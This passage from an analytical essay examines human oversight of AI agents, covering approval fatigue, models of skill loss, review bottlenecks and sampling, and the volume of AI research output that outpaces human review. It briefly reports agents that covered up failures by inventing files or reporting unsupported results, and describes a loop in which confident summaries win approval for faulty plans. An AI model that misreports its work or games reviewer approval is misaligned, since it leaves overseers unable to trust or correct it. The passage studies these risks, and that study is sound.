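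People may also defer to colleagues about as readily as to machines. Researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI system or a human expert, and the physicians' accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. A person checking a colleague's work can therefore miss errors in much the same way, particularly if they see the colleague's answer before forming their own.

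### Approving the work of AI agents

Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents make all of these problems worse. A person who uses an agent has to pursue their own goal and supervise the agent at the same time. They need to follow its plan, tool choices and results, which it produces faster than anyone can read. The agent also keeps asking for permission, mostly for harmless steps, which leads to approval fatigue. Because the person has done little of the work, they know less about the state of the task when a request should be refused. Over months or years, they also get less practice at the thinking that would let them recognise a bad request.

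Some direct evidence supports the early parts of this argument, that people have trouble noticing and understanding errors. Dhanorkar and colleagues, whom Mitchell and colleagues cite, found that experienced developers took shortcuts when they supervised coding agents. Some treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do, or assumed that code was correct because it had passed its tests. Developers also became distant from the code they had to review, and then struggled to find and fix even simple problems. Mitchell and colleagues rely heavily on people's own accounts of supervising agents as evidence for approval fatigue, which affects the decision to step in.

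Researchers can't tell from approval records alone whether reviewers have stopped reading. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, the extra reviews were approvals without comment. The reviewers may have been tired or overloaded, or they may have found nothing wrong. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by planting known errors in the agent's work and comparing how many of the errors reviewers catch at the start and end of a long session. A drop during the session would suggest fatigue.

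The evidence is weaker on whether people take over in time and whether they lose skill in the long term. Mitchell and colleagues infer the danger of a late or clumsy takeover largely from research on older kinds of automation. The older findings won't apply equally to every task, because the time available to step in varies. An agent that deletes a database may leave its user less time than a failing autopilot leaves a pilot, while one that drafts a report leaves hours. Mitchell and colleagues also base their case for lasting harm to people's thinking partly on the brain-activity study of essay writers, whose analysis other researchers have criticised. They cite no study that tested people before and after months of supervising agents. Supervising agents may well make people worse at oversight within a single session, but lasting skill loss from it remains unproven.

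Mitchell and colleagues also describe a potential feedback loop. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback and often judge agents by how users respond to them. Suppose an alert reviewer approves 90% of sound plans and 20% of faulty ones, while a tired reviewer approves 90% and 75%. The difference in approval rates, which training uses to favor sound plans, shrinks from 70 percentage points to 15. If a confidently worded summary then raises approval of faulty plans from 75% to 90%, training will reward a well-presented faulty plan as much as a sound one. Later versions of the agent would produce more such summaries, and people would examine the plans even less.

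Each part of this loop is plausible. People tend to prefer and trust models that agree with them, and some agents have covered up failures by inventing files or reporting results they could not support. But Mitchell and colleagues do not show the whole loop in any deployed agent. The loop would also require developers to treat approvals as a sign of quality without checking them against results, for example by testing whether the approved code works.

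Mitchell and colleagues warn that training based on the preferences of tired or poorly informed people could reward the behaviour those people fail to catch. This is their reply to people who expect better training to remove the need for close supervision. They also note that developers are turning to feedback from other AI systems, partly for economic reasons, and see this as a further reason not to count on human feedback to correct the models. That concern is fair, but the shift would also reduce the first risk, because a reviewer's careless approval can't distort training that doesn't use it.

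## Two models of how better automation weakens human skill

Most studies have tested people only once or twice, with a single version of a machine, so they can't show what happens to people's skill as the machine keeps improving. Some researchers have built mathematical models to examine this. In two of these models, a better machine leaves people less skilled. Gan and Gan model an organisation that foresees the loss of skill and decides how much of it to accept. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model people who gradually come to depend on the machine and struggle to stop.

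### A measure of checking skill

A reviewer who rejects every software change will catch every faulty one, so counting caught errors isn't enough to measure skill. Gan and Gan use the sensitivity index d' ("d-prime"), which psychologists developed to measure how well people pick out a signal from noise. It compares the hit rate (the share of faulty changes that a reviewer flags) with the false-alarm rate (the share of sound changes that the reviewer flags by mistake):

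d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(5%) is −1.645. A reviewer who flags half of the faulty changes and 5% of the sound ones therefore has a d' of 0 − (−1.645), or 1.645. A reviewer who flags 90% of both the faulty and the sound changes has a d' of 0, since they can't tell the two apart.

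When a person and an automated checker supply independent evidence about the same change, the squares of their d' values add up. Gan and Gan split the total into three parts:

d'² = baseline + human skill (K) + checker

Gan and Gan set the baseline d'², for what people can see without special training, at 0.25. Suppose trained reviewers add 2.46. Without a checker, d'² is 2.71 and they catch 50% of errors at a false-alarm rate of 5%. A checker that adds 6.25 raises d'² to 8.96, and the reviewers and checker together catch 91% at the same false-alarm rate.

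While a better checker is working, it makes extra human skill less valuable because it leaves fewer errors for people to catch. If these reviewers gained one more unit of skill, they would catch 11 more errors in every hundred with no checker, about seven more in every hundred with a weak checker worth 2.25, and about one more in every thousand with a strong checker worth 16.

This effect can reverse, with better checking making human skill more valuable, if the organisation tolerates a false-alarm rate of less than about 2.3% and catches less than half of the errors. Gan and Gan prove that the effect holds when the checker catches at least half of the errors working with only untrained people.

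### An organisation that lets skill go

In Gan and Gan's model, an organisation loses 15% of its checking skill each period. It can replace the lost skill by training people or by letting them do some routine checks by hand, which is slower than leaving the work to the machine. Its managers know that skill fades and that the checker will sometimes fail. They choose the mix with the lowest expected cost over time, including the full harm from every missed error.

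The table shows what three such organisations do. They differ only in the quality of their checker, and each one's checker fails after a long time without an interruption.

| | Weak checker | Medium checker | Strong checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine work kept for practice | 100% | 31% | 0% |
| Human skill (K) | 5.12 | 2.46 | 0.48 |
| Errors caught while the checker works | 86.8% | 91.1% | 99.3% |
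| Errors caught when it first fails | 75.0% | 50.0% | 21.5% |
| One period later | 75.6% | 56.7% | 36.2% |
| Five periods later | 77.1% | 69.7% | 62.6% |
| Ten periods later | 77.8% | 74.6% | 71.5% |

These figures all come from a simulation. Gan and Gan chose the rates and costs as an illustration, and a "period" has no fixed length. The simulation shows that a sensible organisation could end up with reviewers who catch 21.5% of errors, compared with 12.6% for people with no special training. It doesn't show that this has happened in any real organisation.

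The organisation with the strong checker recovers quickly because it starts training at once. Rebuilding skill is worthwhile in this model because a failed checker has an 88% chance of still being down in the next period. But the average interruption lasts only about eight periods, and for most of that time the organisation catches fewer errors than the one with the weak checker. Its recovery would also be slower in most real workplaces, because training in the simulation raises skill by the next period, while a real recruit may need months or years.

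The length of each interruption matters as well as the total downtime. Two checkers can each be down 20% of the time, one for single periods at random and the other for long stretches. With random interruptions, a first unit of skill is worth 2.46 to the organisation whether the checker is working or down. With long interruptions, it is worth 1.98 while the checker is working and 4.38 while it is down. Managers who expect rare but long interruptions therefore have more reason to put off training until one begins.

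### Enough skill to last until help arrives

Training that starts after the checker fails can't improve the decisions people make before it takes effect. Gan and Gan work out how much skill an organisation needs at the start of an interruption to stay above a required level until then:

K ≥ K* / q^(L−1)

Here K* is the required level, q is the share of skill that survives each period, and L is the number of periods before new training counts. Suppose the required level is 1, 90% of skill survives each period and training takes four periods. An organisation that starts at 1 falls to 0.90, 0.81 and then 0.729 before anyone new is ready. To still have 1 at the fourth decision, it must start with 1 / 0.9³, or about 1.372.

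To catch 90% of errors with 5% false alarms, people need a d' of 1.282 + 1.645 = 2.927. Squaring that and subtracting the baseline gives a required skill of about 8.31. With the same survival rate and training time, the organisation would have to start with about 11.4, more than four times what the organisation with the medium checker has.

The starting reserve can be smaller if trainees are already due to finish during the interruption, or if checking by hand during that time keeps people in practice. Managers can also reduce it by accepting more false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 20%, reaching the 90% target requires a skill of only 4.26, but somebody then has to deal with four times as many false alarms.

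### Lowest cost and a minimum standard

The organisation with the strong checker has made a reasonable choice by its own measure, because over a long simulated history it misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the organisation with the weak checker. But during interruptions it misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0% for the other organisation. Interruptions are uncommon, so they have little effect on the average.

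A minimum standard works differently because it applies whenever the checker fails, however rarely. Gan and Gan calculate the cost of requiring every organisation to be able to catch at least 50% of errors at any time without its checker. The requirement adds nothing to the lowest achievable cost with the weak or medium checker, because organisations using them already have enough skill, but it adds about 15% with the strong checker.

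Which goal is better depends on the consequences of errors. A company that checks invoices can probably accept a bad week if it makes fewer mistakes over the year. That trade-off is a bad one where a single missed error could kill someone, or where an attacker can wait for the checker to fail. With a minimum standard, managers also don't have to estimate how often a rare failure will occur, which they can seldom learn from their own records.

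Organisations that don't bear the full harm of their errors keep even less skill. With the medium checker, an organisation that bears 30% of the harm catches only 23% of errors when the checker first fails, instead of 50%. Making it bear all the harm would raise the 23% to 50%, but wouldn't raise the 21.5% in the table for the strong checker, because that figure already assumes the organisation bears all the harm.

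The model leaves out some problems described in earlier sections. Its reviewers never defer to the checker or lose track of a situation. It also treats human and machine mistakes as independent, although people and machines may rely on the same faulty document. Its managers know exactly how much skill their staff have, unlike the managers at the accounting firm.

A better machine may also make skill more expensive to keep. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models people who learn only from cases in which the AI fails. The less often it fails, the more cases they must work through to stay in practice:

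minimum share of cases = forgetting rate / (learning rate × AI failure rate + forgetting rate)

With a forgetting rate of 0.02 and a learning rate of 0.5, people must work on 29% of cases if the AI fails in one case out of ten, and 80% if it fails in one out of a hundred. But this result depends heavily on assuming that people learn nothing from checking correct work. If they learn half as much from a correct case as from a failure, the shares become 6.8% and 7.3%, so the AI's reliability hardly affects how many cases people must work on.

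### People who drift into dependence

Bacteria that live inside insects inspired Park and colleagues' model. The genome of one such species has shrunk from about 4,300 genes to 580, because its host supplies what the lost genes used to provide. In the model, people lose skills to AI in a similar way.

They follow two quantities, both between 0 and 1. H is human capability, where 1 is full competence, and D is delegation, the share of work that people hand to the AI. One equation gives the change in capability at each moment:

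dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first term is learning. People learn at a rate α, but only from the work they still do themselves, which is 1 − D. The factor 1 − H slows learning as they approach full competence, and the factor H + ε slows it when they have little skill to build on. The small number ε, set at 0.01, lets someone with no skill begin to learn. The second term is forgetting. People lose skill at a rate β, in proportion to how much skill they have and how much they delegate.

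The other equation gives the change in delegation:

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

K is now the AI's capability, whereas in Gan and Gan's model it was human skill. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are, and γ sets how strongly they respond to the gap. The last part is social pressure, where D̄ is the average delegation of everyone else and δ sets how much people copy it. The factors D and 1 − D make delegation change slowly when almost nobody or almost everybody has handed over their work.

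Park and colleagues' baseline values show how dependence develops. They set α at 0.05, β at 0.03, and γ and δ at 0.5. Suppose the AI's capability is 0.9, and people start with a capability of 0.8 and delegate 10% of their work. A rough calculation from the two equations gives this path:

| Time step | Delegation | Human capability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.80 |
| 8 | 21% | 0.82 |
| 20 | 91% | 0.73 |
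| 50 | Nearly 100% | 0.30 |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | 0.07 |

At first people improve a little, because they still do most of the work. Delegation then speeds up because the AI is better than they are and their colleagues are starting to use it. By step 20 they have handed over almost everything but have lost less than a tenth of their original capability. An employer who tested them then might conclude that the AI had done little harm. After that they barely practise, and they lose about 3% of their remaining skill at each step.

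With the same AI, people who start with a capability of 0.95 and delegate only 2% of their work instead delegate less and less, and their skill grows, because they are better than the machine and feel little pressure to use it. People's starting point therefore determines where they end up, as long as the AI's capability is below 1.

### The claimed threshold

Park and colleagues also simulated groups of 100 people with some random variation, and raised the AI's capability step by step. Average human capability stayed above 0.80 while the AI's was below 0.80, but fell to 0.594 when the AI's reached 0.85, 0.162 at 0.90 and 0.045 at 0.95. They call the point of steepest fall, near 0.85, a critical threshold.

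This threshold of 0.85 appears only in the simulation. In the equations, skilled people who delegate nothing are safe from dependence until the AI's capability reaches 1, and only random variation pushes some of them into it earlier. The threshold probably also depends on where the simulated people start, which is at about 0.8. It shifts with "scope", the share of tasks the AI can do, which the simulations set at 0.7. The printed equations don't include scope, so the threshold can't be derived from them.

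Park and colleagues place real systems on this scale by dividing an AI model's test scores by those of human experts, using tests of general knowledge, programming, medicine and law. GPT-4 averaged 0.86 in March 2023 and GPT-4.1 averaged 0.96 in April 2025. By this measure AI passed the threshold years ago, though test scores are a poor guide to how much of a job people will hand over. Park and colleagues treat these values as upper limits.

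The model also predicts that forced practice helps. With the AI at 0.9, capability settles at 0.159 without intervention and at 0.305 if people must do 20% of their tasks without AI. The paper describes this as preserving 92% more capability, which is correct but easy to misread as preserving 92% of it. These people would still have less than a third of full competence. Requiring 40% unaided work only raises capability to 0.528. An AI that breaks down a quarter of the time has a similar effect, raising capability from 0.127 to 0.346, because people must do the work themselves when it is down.

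People might use the time they save to get better at something else. Park and colleagues tested this with a version of their model with two skills. Total capability rose slightly when people put all the freed time into the skill the AI lacked, but both skills collapsed once the AI could do both. This fits what happened with calculators, which left students plenty of harder mathematics to practise.

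### How well the evidence supports the model

Park and colleagues estimated the forgetting rate β in four fields. For each field, they took a single figure for how much skill people had lost over a given period and calculated the rate that would produce that loss.

| Field | Loss used | Time | Forgetting rate | What the original study examined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 17% | 4 sessions | 0.047 per session | Exam marks of students with and without a chatbot |
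| Colonoscopy | 21% | 12 weeks | 0.020 per week | Doctors' unaided detection before and after AI arrived |
| Finding one's way | 30% | 36 months | 0.010 per month | GPS use and changes in spatial memory |
| Flying | 38% | 240 months | 0.002 per month | What pilots were thinking about in a simulator |

Any loss over any length of time gives exactly one rate, so this method would have "fitted" whatever the studies found. Park and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the value is that the same equations work across very different fields. However, equations with an adjustable rate would have fitted any four losses.

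Several of the losses are also unsuitable for the model. The Turkish students who used a chatbot did worse than other students, but nobody showed that they did worse than before, so they probably learned less rather than forgot. For navigation, Park and colleagues use the small follow-up in Dahmani and Bohbot's *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (2020), which they summarise as a correlation of −0.68 between GPS use and spatial memory. A correlation of that size could occur with an average loss of 5% or 50%, so it can't establish the 30% figure.

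The figure for flying is weaker still. Park and colleagues treat the 38% of pilots who failed certain tasks as if the average pilot had lost 38% of their skill. But if many pilots had been close to the pass mark, a very small loss of skill across the group could make 38% fail. They credit the figure to *Thoughts in flight* (Casner and Schooler, 2014), in which 18 pilots flew one arrival into New York and reported every two minutes what was on their minds. The study had no earlier test of the pilots' skill for comparison. It found that more of the pilots' thoughts were about planning ahead when they used more automation (56% against 29%).

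The colonoscopy figure at least compares the same doctors before and after AI, but the calibration attributes the whole fall to forgetting. Some of it may be due to the change in patients or, as Sánchez suggests, the time of year. The margin of error alone allows any rate from about 0.005 to 0.038 per week. The calibration also leaves out learning, although the Polish doctors still did nearly half their examinations without AI.

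Later results fit the estimate poorly. If skill declined at a rate of 0.020 per week, the experienced doctors whom Pedersen and colleagues studied in Norway would have gone from finding polyps in 28.3% of patients to about 22% after twelve weeks with AI. They found polyps in 27.2% when they worked without it again. They may have recovered by then, or never have relied on the AI, so this doesn't refute the model. Over three years, the same rate would leave less than 5% of the original skill, but the Japanese doctors who worked with and without AI for that long showed no decline in their unaided work.

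### Mathematics scores in 15 countries

Park and colleagues' largest test uses scores from PISA, an international assessment of 15-year-olds, for 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. They had no data on how much schoolwork students delegated to machines, so they used the share of people with internet access as a proxy. The model accounts for 94.6% of the variation in 102 scores with three adjustable numbers. Simpler curves that treat each country separately fit slightly better but need 16 or 30 numbers, and Park and colleagues' model ranks higher under a standard statistical measure that penalises complexity.

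This result is less impressive than it sounds. Countries' scores differ much more from one another than they change over time, and the model's curves apparently start from each country's own first score. If so, they would match most of the variation even if the model's explanation of the decline were wrong. The penalty for complexity would also be unfair to the simpler curves, which need an adjustable number for each country's starting level.

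Internet access is also a very rough measure of delegation, since a student may use it to copy homework, watch a mathematics lesson or play games. Average scores across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, fell by 11 points between 2003 and 2018 and by another 17 by 2022, after the pandemic had closed schools. Park and colleagues accept that the comparison can't establish a cause. They also write that the evidence so far is about the forgetting rates and not the threshold, which they call a hypothesis.

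### Is the loss permanent?

Park and colleagues' equations imply that a society that lost a skill by delegating it for a decade would get halfway back to full competence after roughly another decade of practice without AI. The paper instead claims that recovery would take centuries. Its supplement states that people who start with no skill and stop using AI need about 2,000 time steps to reach a capability of 0.5, but a separate analysis in the paper gives 78 steps, and solving the learning equation directly gives about 92. People who delegate everything also take about 92 steps to fall from 0.8 to 0.05.

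People in the model are trapped because they keep delegating. While the AI is available and better than they are, they have no reason to take the work back, however quickly they could relearn it. This worry is plausible, but an employer can change how much people delegate with a rule, which would not help if they could no longer recover the skill.

Even 92 steps may overestimate how long people who once had the skill need to relearn it. The learning equation depends only on present capability, so in the model an expert who has fallen to 0.1 relearns at the same speed as a beginner who has just reached 0.1. Relearning experiments suggest instead that people relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, an effect called savings. *Reexposure to a sensorimotor perturbation produces opposite effects* describes savings in areas including conditioning, procedural learning and memory for paired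 items. The slow start that Park and colleagues assume fits never-skilling better, especially in a profession with no one left who can teach.

Some of the simulations include new generations by replacing 2% of people at each step with newcomers who have the average skill of those already there. As the average falls, each group of newcomers starts lower. When newcomers always started with a skill of 0.5, as they might if schools kept teaching it, people still became dependent, but more slowly. Better training programmes and written records would speed up recovery. If they raised ε from 0.01 to 0.25, the paper's recovery time would fall from 78 steps to 28.

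### What would tell the models apart

The quick recovery in Gan and Gan's model is also an assumption. In the model, an hour of training adds as much skill to a team that has almost none as to a team of experts, and managers can always find someone to provide it. Neither model accounts for people having once known how to do the work. The two papers therefore differ on recovery because they describe learning differently, and no experiment has yet settled the question.

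The models also differ on why people lose skill, which affects what an employer should do. The managers in Gan and Gan's model already know about the loss, so a report on their staff's declining skills would change nothing. They would respond to a minimum standard or to having to pay for more of the harm. The people in Park and colleagues' model never consider the future, and giving managers regular test results might be enough to make them act. The accounting firm looks more like Park and colleagues' model, since its managers hadn't fully recognised what was happening, but it is a single case. Researchers could ask managers to predict how their staff would score without the machine and then test the staff. Accurate predictions would favour Gan and Gan's account.

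Gan and Gan propose a study that would give teams a checking tool in random order, record how much they practise and train, and regularly test them without the tool. Randomly chosen teams would also receive extra training, to show whether it prevents a decline. The tests would have to be large. With 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, the standard error of a team's d'² is about 0.8, which is larger than the 0.37 that the team with the medium checker would lose in a period without practice. Researchers would need to combine results from many teams or wait several periods between tests.

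That study could test for a threshold if it gave different teams tools of different quality. Park and colleagues predict that skill collapses suddenly once the tool is good enough, so a smooth decline would be evidence against their model. To test recovery, researchers would also have to take the tool away, as Pedersen and colleagues did, but from people who had lost much more skill than the Norwegian doctors. Under Park and colleagues' model, those people would improve very slowly at first and then faster, whereas under Gan and Gan's, the same amount of training would add as much skill at the start as later. Including beginners with equally low scores would show whether the former experts relearn faster than beginners learn, which neither model allows for.

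## When machines have to wait for people

A reviewer who has kept every skill still needs time to read and decide, and the human brain limits how quickly anyone can do either.

### Ten bits per second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information per second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so ten bits can pick out one possibility among 1,024.

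They base their calculation for typing on an advanced typist, who produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits per second. Meister told The Transmitter that, at this rate, the typist could produce any of about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second. The calculation counts only differences that matter to the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that pressing a key slightly harder adds no information because the text stays the same.

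The figure is low even when people only have to take in information, without moving their fingers. One record holder in blindfolded Rubik's cube solving studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds before putting on the blindfold. A cube has about 2^65 arrangements, so the contestant took in 65 bits at about 12 bits per second. A memory champion learned the order of a shuffled deck of cards, about 226 bits, at 18 bits per second. Zheng and Meister's other figures range from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects, so 10 is a rough order of magnitude, not a fixed limit. The senses take in about a billion bits per second, and nobody has explained why people act on so little of it.

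Critics mostly object to what the figure leaves out. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes a published comment in which Sauerbrei and Pruszynski argue that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thinking but not for the unconscious control of movement. Sauerbrei has called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight", according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). Reviewing a contract or a software change is deliberate thinking, so this objection barely weakens the estimate here.

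Still, a manager can't use the estimate to work out how long a review should take. A 500-word page has about 2,500 characters, or 2,500 bits. Reading it at 10 bits per second would take more than four minutes, and most adults read faster. The figure also depends on how predictable the material is. Expert typists slow down sharply when copying random letters because they can't guess what comes next. Likewise, a reviewer who knows a program well should get through a routine change faster than a stranger would. If so, reviewers who become less familiar with the code will be slower as well as less accurate, and skill loss will worsen the bottleneck.

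A decision to approve or reject carries at most one bit of information, however much thought went into it, so a low information rate doesn't imply poor judgement.

For oversight, it matters more that people pursue one line of thought at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. Working memory, which holds the information a person is currently using, is also small. Psychologists commonly estimate that it holds about four items, a figure Nelson Cowan popularized in a 2001 review. An item can be a familiar pattern as well as a single fact, so an expert can fit more into four items than a beginner can. This limit makes it hard to work out in one's head how six software changes affect each other, but a person who takes notes and has enough time can still judge them well.

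Better equipment would do little to raise an individual's speed. Zheng and Meister predict that even a brain implant would carry a person's thoughts to a computer at only about 10 bits per second. But an organisation can get more reviewing done by adding reviewers, since ten people can read ten changes at once.

### Why faster machines gain less and less

Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, gives the most that a process can gain when only part of it speeds up. If human review takes a fraction h of the original time, and machines do the rest s times faster than before, then

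overall speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Suppose a software change takes ten hours from start to finish, and a person spends two of them reviewing it. Then h is 0.2.

| Speed-up of everything except review | Total time | Overall speed-up | Review's share of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 hours | 1 | 20% |
| 2 times | 6 hours | 1.7 | 33% |
| 10 times | 2.8 hours | 3.6 | 71% |
| 100 times | 2.08 hours | 4.8 | 96% |
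| Unlimited | 2 hours | 5 | 100% |

If a ten-hour process includes two hours of human review, faster machines can make the whole process at most five times faster. Once the machines do the other eight hours of work ten times faster, doubling their speed again saves 24 minutes, while halving the review time saves an hour. A manager who wants more speed will then look at shortening the review, even though the reviewer is no slower than before.

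The law covers how long a single change takes when its steps happen one after another. It doesn't limit how many changes an organisation completes in a week, because the machines can start on the next change while a person reviews the last one, and the organisation can hire more reviewers. The weekly total depends on whether the reviewers can keep up with the incoming changes.

### When the queue stops clearing

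Suppose a team has 100 hours a week for reviewing and receives 60 changes a week, each of which takes an hour to review. The reviewers are busy 60% of the time. If submissions double and each review still takes an hour, 120 hours of work arrive every week, but the team can finish only 100 changes, so the backlog grows by 20 a week. After ten weeks, 200 changes are waiting, which would take two weeks to clear even if nothing new came in.

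Delays get much worse well before reviewers run out of time. Work arrives unevenly, so a queue forms whenever several changes come in together, and busy reviewers have less slack in which to clear it. In the simplest textbook model, a single reviewer faces random arrivals and randomly varying review times, and the average wait before a review starts is

wait = average review time × ρ / (1 − ρ)

Here ρ is the share of time the reviewer is busy. If reviews take an hour on average, the wait is 1.5 hours when the reviewer is busy 60% of the time, 4 hours at 80% and 9 hours at 90%. If submissions rise by half, taking the reviewer from 60% to 90%, the wait becomes six times as long. At 100% or above, the formula no longer applies because the queue never settles.

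In practice, organisations usually react before the backlog grows without limit. They can add reviewers, shorten the reviews, let some work through unreviewed, or deliberately slow the machines down.

### A company where output doubled

The example of doubled submissions is close to what happened at the software company that He and colleagues studied. They followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, and the load on each reviewer doubled.

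Waiting times rose to a peak in 2025, when one in ten merged pull requests took more than about 66 hours from first commit to merge. The figure fell in early 2026 because more pull requests were merged without a reviewer's written comment, some of them through automatic approval. Careful review was still slower than before the surge. Among pull requests that did receive a written comment, the slowest tenth took more than about 63 hours before the surge, about 114 hours at the peak, and about 73 hours in 2026.

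Human review also grew, but more slowly than the amount of code. A rough calculation from the published shares suggests that the number of pull requests reviewed by at least one person grew about 2.4-fold, and the number that received a written comment about 1.7-fold. The number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier one fell slightly. It should have risen if those reviews had been catching many serious faults. He and colleagues also found that in the week after an AI-written change was merged, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the company's code, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature. They seem to have been busier in general, rather than with repairs in particular.

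The company reviewed a smaller share of its code without a sudden rise in visible faults, but the number of reversals still grew as the volume of code increased. By the end, reversals per developer had risen about 1.4-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests in the same analysis. The study can't show why the share of pull requests that were reversed stayed low. The skipped reviews may seldom have found anything, or the automated reviewers may have caught the same faults.

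### Research tasks that still need people

In AI research, how much people have to do depends on how much of the work machines can do alone. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports Anthropic's figures for August 2026. Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work, completing most of each task from a general request while a person supervised, corrected its course and approved the result. It at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work.

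So people still took part in the work that Claude led. The paper points out that, under this definition, they could approve a result without understanding it. Such approval would take less time but would probably also catch fewer errors. The figures don't show how long people's part took or which tasks needed them most.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, calculates how much the remaining human tasks would hold research back if computing power were unlimited. The most research that a lab could then do is

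maximum research capacity = L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

L is the amount of human research labour, which is also what the lab would produce without AI. α is the share of research tasks that AI can perform, with longer tasks counting for more. σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how far extra work on one task can make up for too little work on another. At σ = 0, extra work can't make up for the shortfall at all, and it does so more easily as σ approaches 1.

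If α = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, then 1 − α is 0.1 and the exponent is 1/0.5 = 2, so the maximum is L/0.1², or 100 times L. A factor of ten comes from the researchers, because they can all move to the remaining tenth of the tasks and give each one ten times as much work. Another factor of ten comes from the unlimited AI work on the other tasks, which partly makes up for the slower human ones.

| Share of tasks AI can do (α) | Maximum if σ = 0 | Maximum if σ = 0.5 | Maximum if σ = 0.61 |
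|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 L | 4 L | 6 L |
| 80% | 5 L | 25 L | 62 L |
| 90% | 10 L | 100 L | 366 L |
| 99% | 100 L | 10,000 L | about 134,000 L |

With σ = 0, the formula gives the same limit as Amdahl's law, so research can grow at most fivefold if people must do 20% of the tasks. Tadepalli uses σ = 0.61 as the baseline but treats anything from 0 to 0.83 as possible, so the cap is very uncertain. Real labs also fall short of the cap because they have limited computing power. If a lab's AI supplied 99 times as much labour as its researchers, the model would give about 55 L for α = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, compared with a cap of 100 L.

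People may not be the main bottleneck. In 80% of Tadepalli's simulations, sustained acceleration depended more on how quickly AI becomes cheaper to run than on how quickly it takes over human tasks. That result relies on the strong assumption that AI can do every task below a certain length and none above it. If the kind of task matters too, people may have to keep doing some fairly short tasks for a long time. A rule requiring a person to approve each result would have the same effect, however capable the AI became.

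Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, treat human labour as one of several possible bottlenecks, alongside data and the computing power needed for experiments. A lab that removed people from the process to save time might soon have to wait for its experiments to finish instead.

### Too much to read

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* argues that the volume of AI work will overwhelm human oversight long before the work becomes too difficult for any person to judge. Researchers who study how people could supervise very capable AI have long worried about that difficulty. But a reviewer may be able to understand all of 500 changes and have time to check only 50. In AI research, a fault in one of the other 450 could end up in a trained model, where it may be hard to detect and may take a new training run to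 fix.

This argument doesn't depend on anyone losing skill or on AI becoming superhuman. The paper supports it partly with remarks from people inside the labs, quoting an OpenAI researcher known as roon, who thinks people were still reading the code as recently as one or one and a half model generations ago. Such remarks show how some staff see their work, but they don't measure how much of a lab's code goes unread.

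The paper's figures from public code repositories are more informative. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%, while human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier level for pull requests with traces of AI and to 46% for the rest. Multiplying these figures suggests that reviewers wrote about as many comments as before, or slightly more, but spread them over nearly three times as much code. This estimate is rough because the figures cover somewhat different sets of code. But it resembles the pattern at He and colleagues' company, where the median reviewer commented on no more pull requests than before.

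We would expect both results if people have a fairly fixed amount of attention for careful review. But the fall in comments could have other explanations. Automated reviewers may now point out the small problems that people used to mention, and AI may write longer code for the same job.

### Checking only part of the work

The main reply to the volume argument is that nobody has to read everything. People can check a random sample, set rules for what needs a review, or read summaries. Most large organisations already supervise their human staff in these ways, but each method has a drawback.

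Random sampling is good at detecting common problems. If 5% of a team's work is faulty and the checkers recognise every fault they see, 90 random checks have a 99% chance of finding at least one. If 25% is faulty, 17 checks are enough. But if one change in a thousand is dangerous, 90 checks have only about a 9% chance of finding one, and it takes about 2,300 to raise the chance to 90%. A company that checks a tenth of its changes can learn that its code is getting worse, but about nine out of ten faulty changes will still go through unchecked. That may be acceptable for billing software whose errors the company can correct later, but sampling is a poor safeguard against a single change that could expose every customer's records.

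With rules, people make a decision once and a machine applies it thousands of times. For example, a company might let small changes to a website's wording through automatically but require a person to review anything that affects passwords. One recommendation is that companies decide in advance which changes can skip human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer look at. But the company loses judgement about individual cases. A rule that looks only at the size or location of a change will let through one that is dangerous because of something elsewhere in the program.

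Software can also sort the work by learning from past decisions. *Innovating with Generative AI* proposes this for companies that have more product ideas than their staff can assess, because overloaded evaluators fall back on shortcuts that count against unusual ideas. The proposed method combines AI ratings with past human ratings, so that people see only the submissions that need careful thought. But the paper warns that AI trained on a panel's past decisions will copy the panel's biases. The software could then screen out an unusual idea before anyone reads it.

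Summaries save the most reading, and many developers already use AI in a similar way. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, while only 13% used it to decide which pull requests deserved their attention. A reviewer who reads 200 words instead of 10,000 can cover fifty times as many changes in the same time. However, the reviewer can't notice a problem that the summary leaves out, and an AI that misunderstood the code when writing it may repeat the mistake when describing it. Checking some summaries against the full work would show how often these failures occur, but the people checking would still have to be able to read the code.

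## When a human reviewer stops improving decisions

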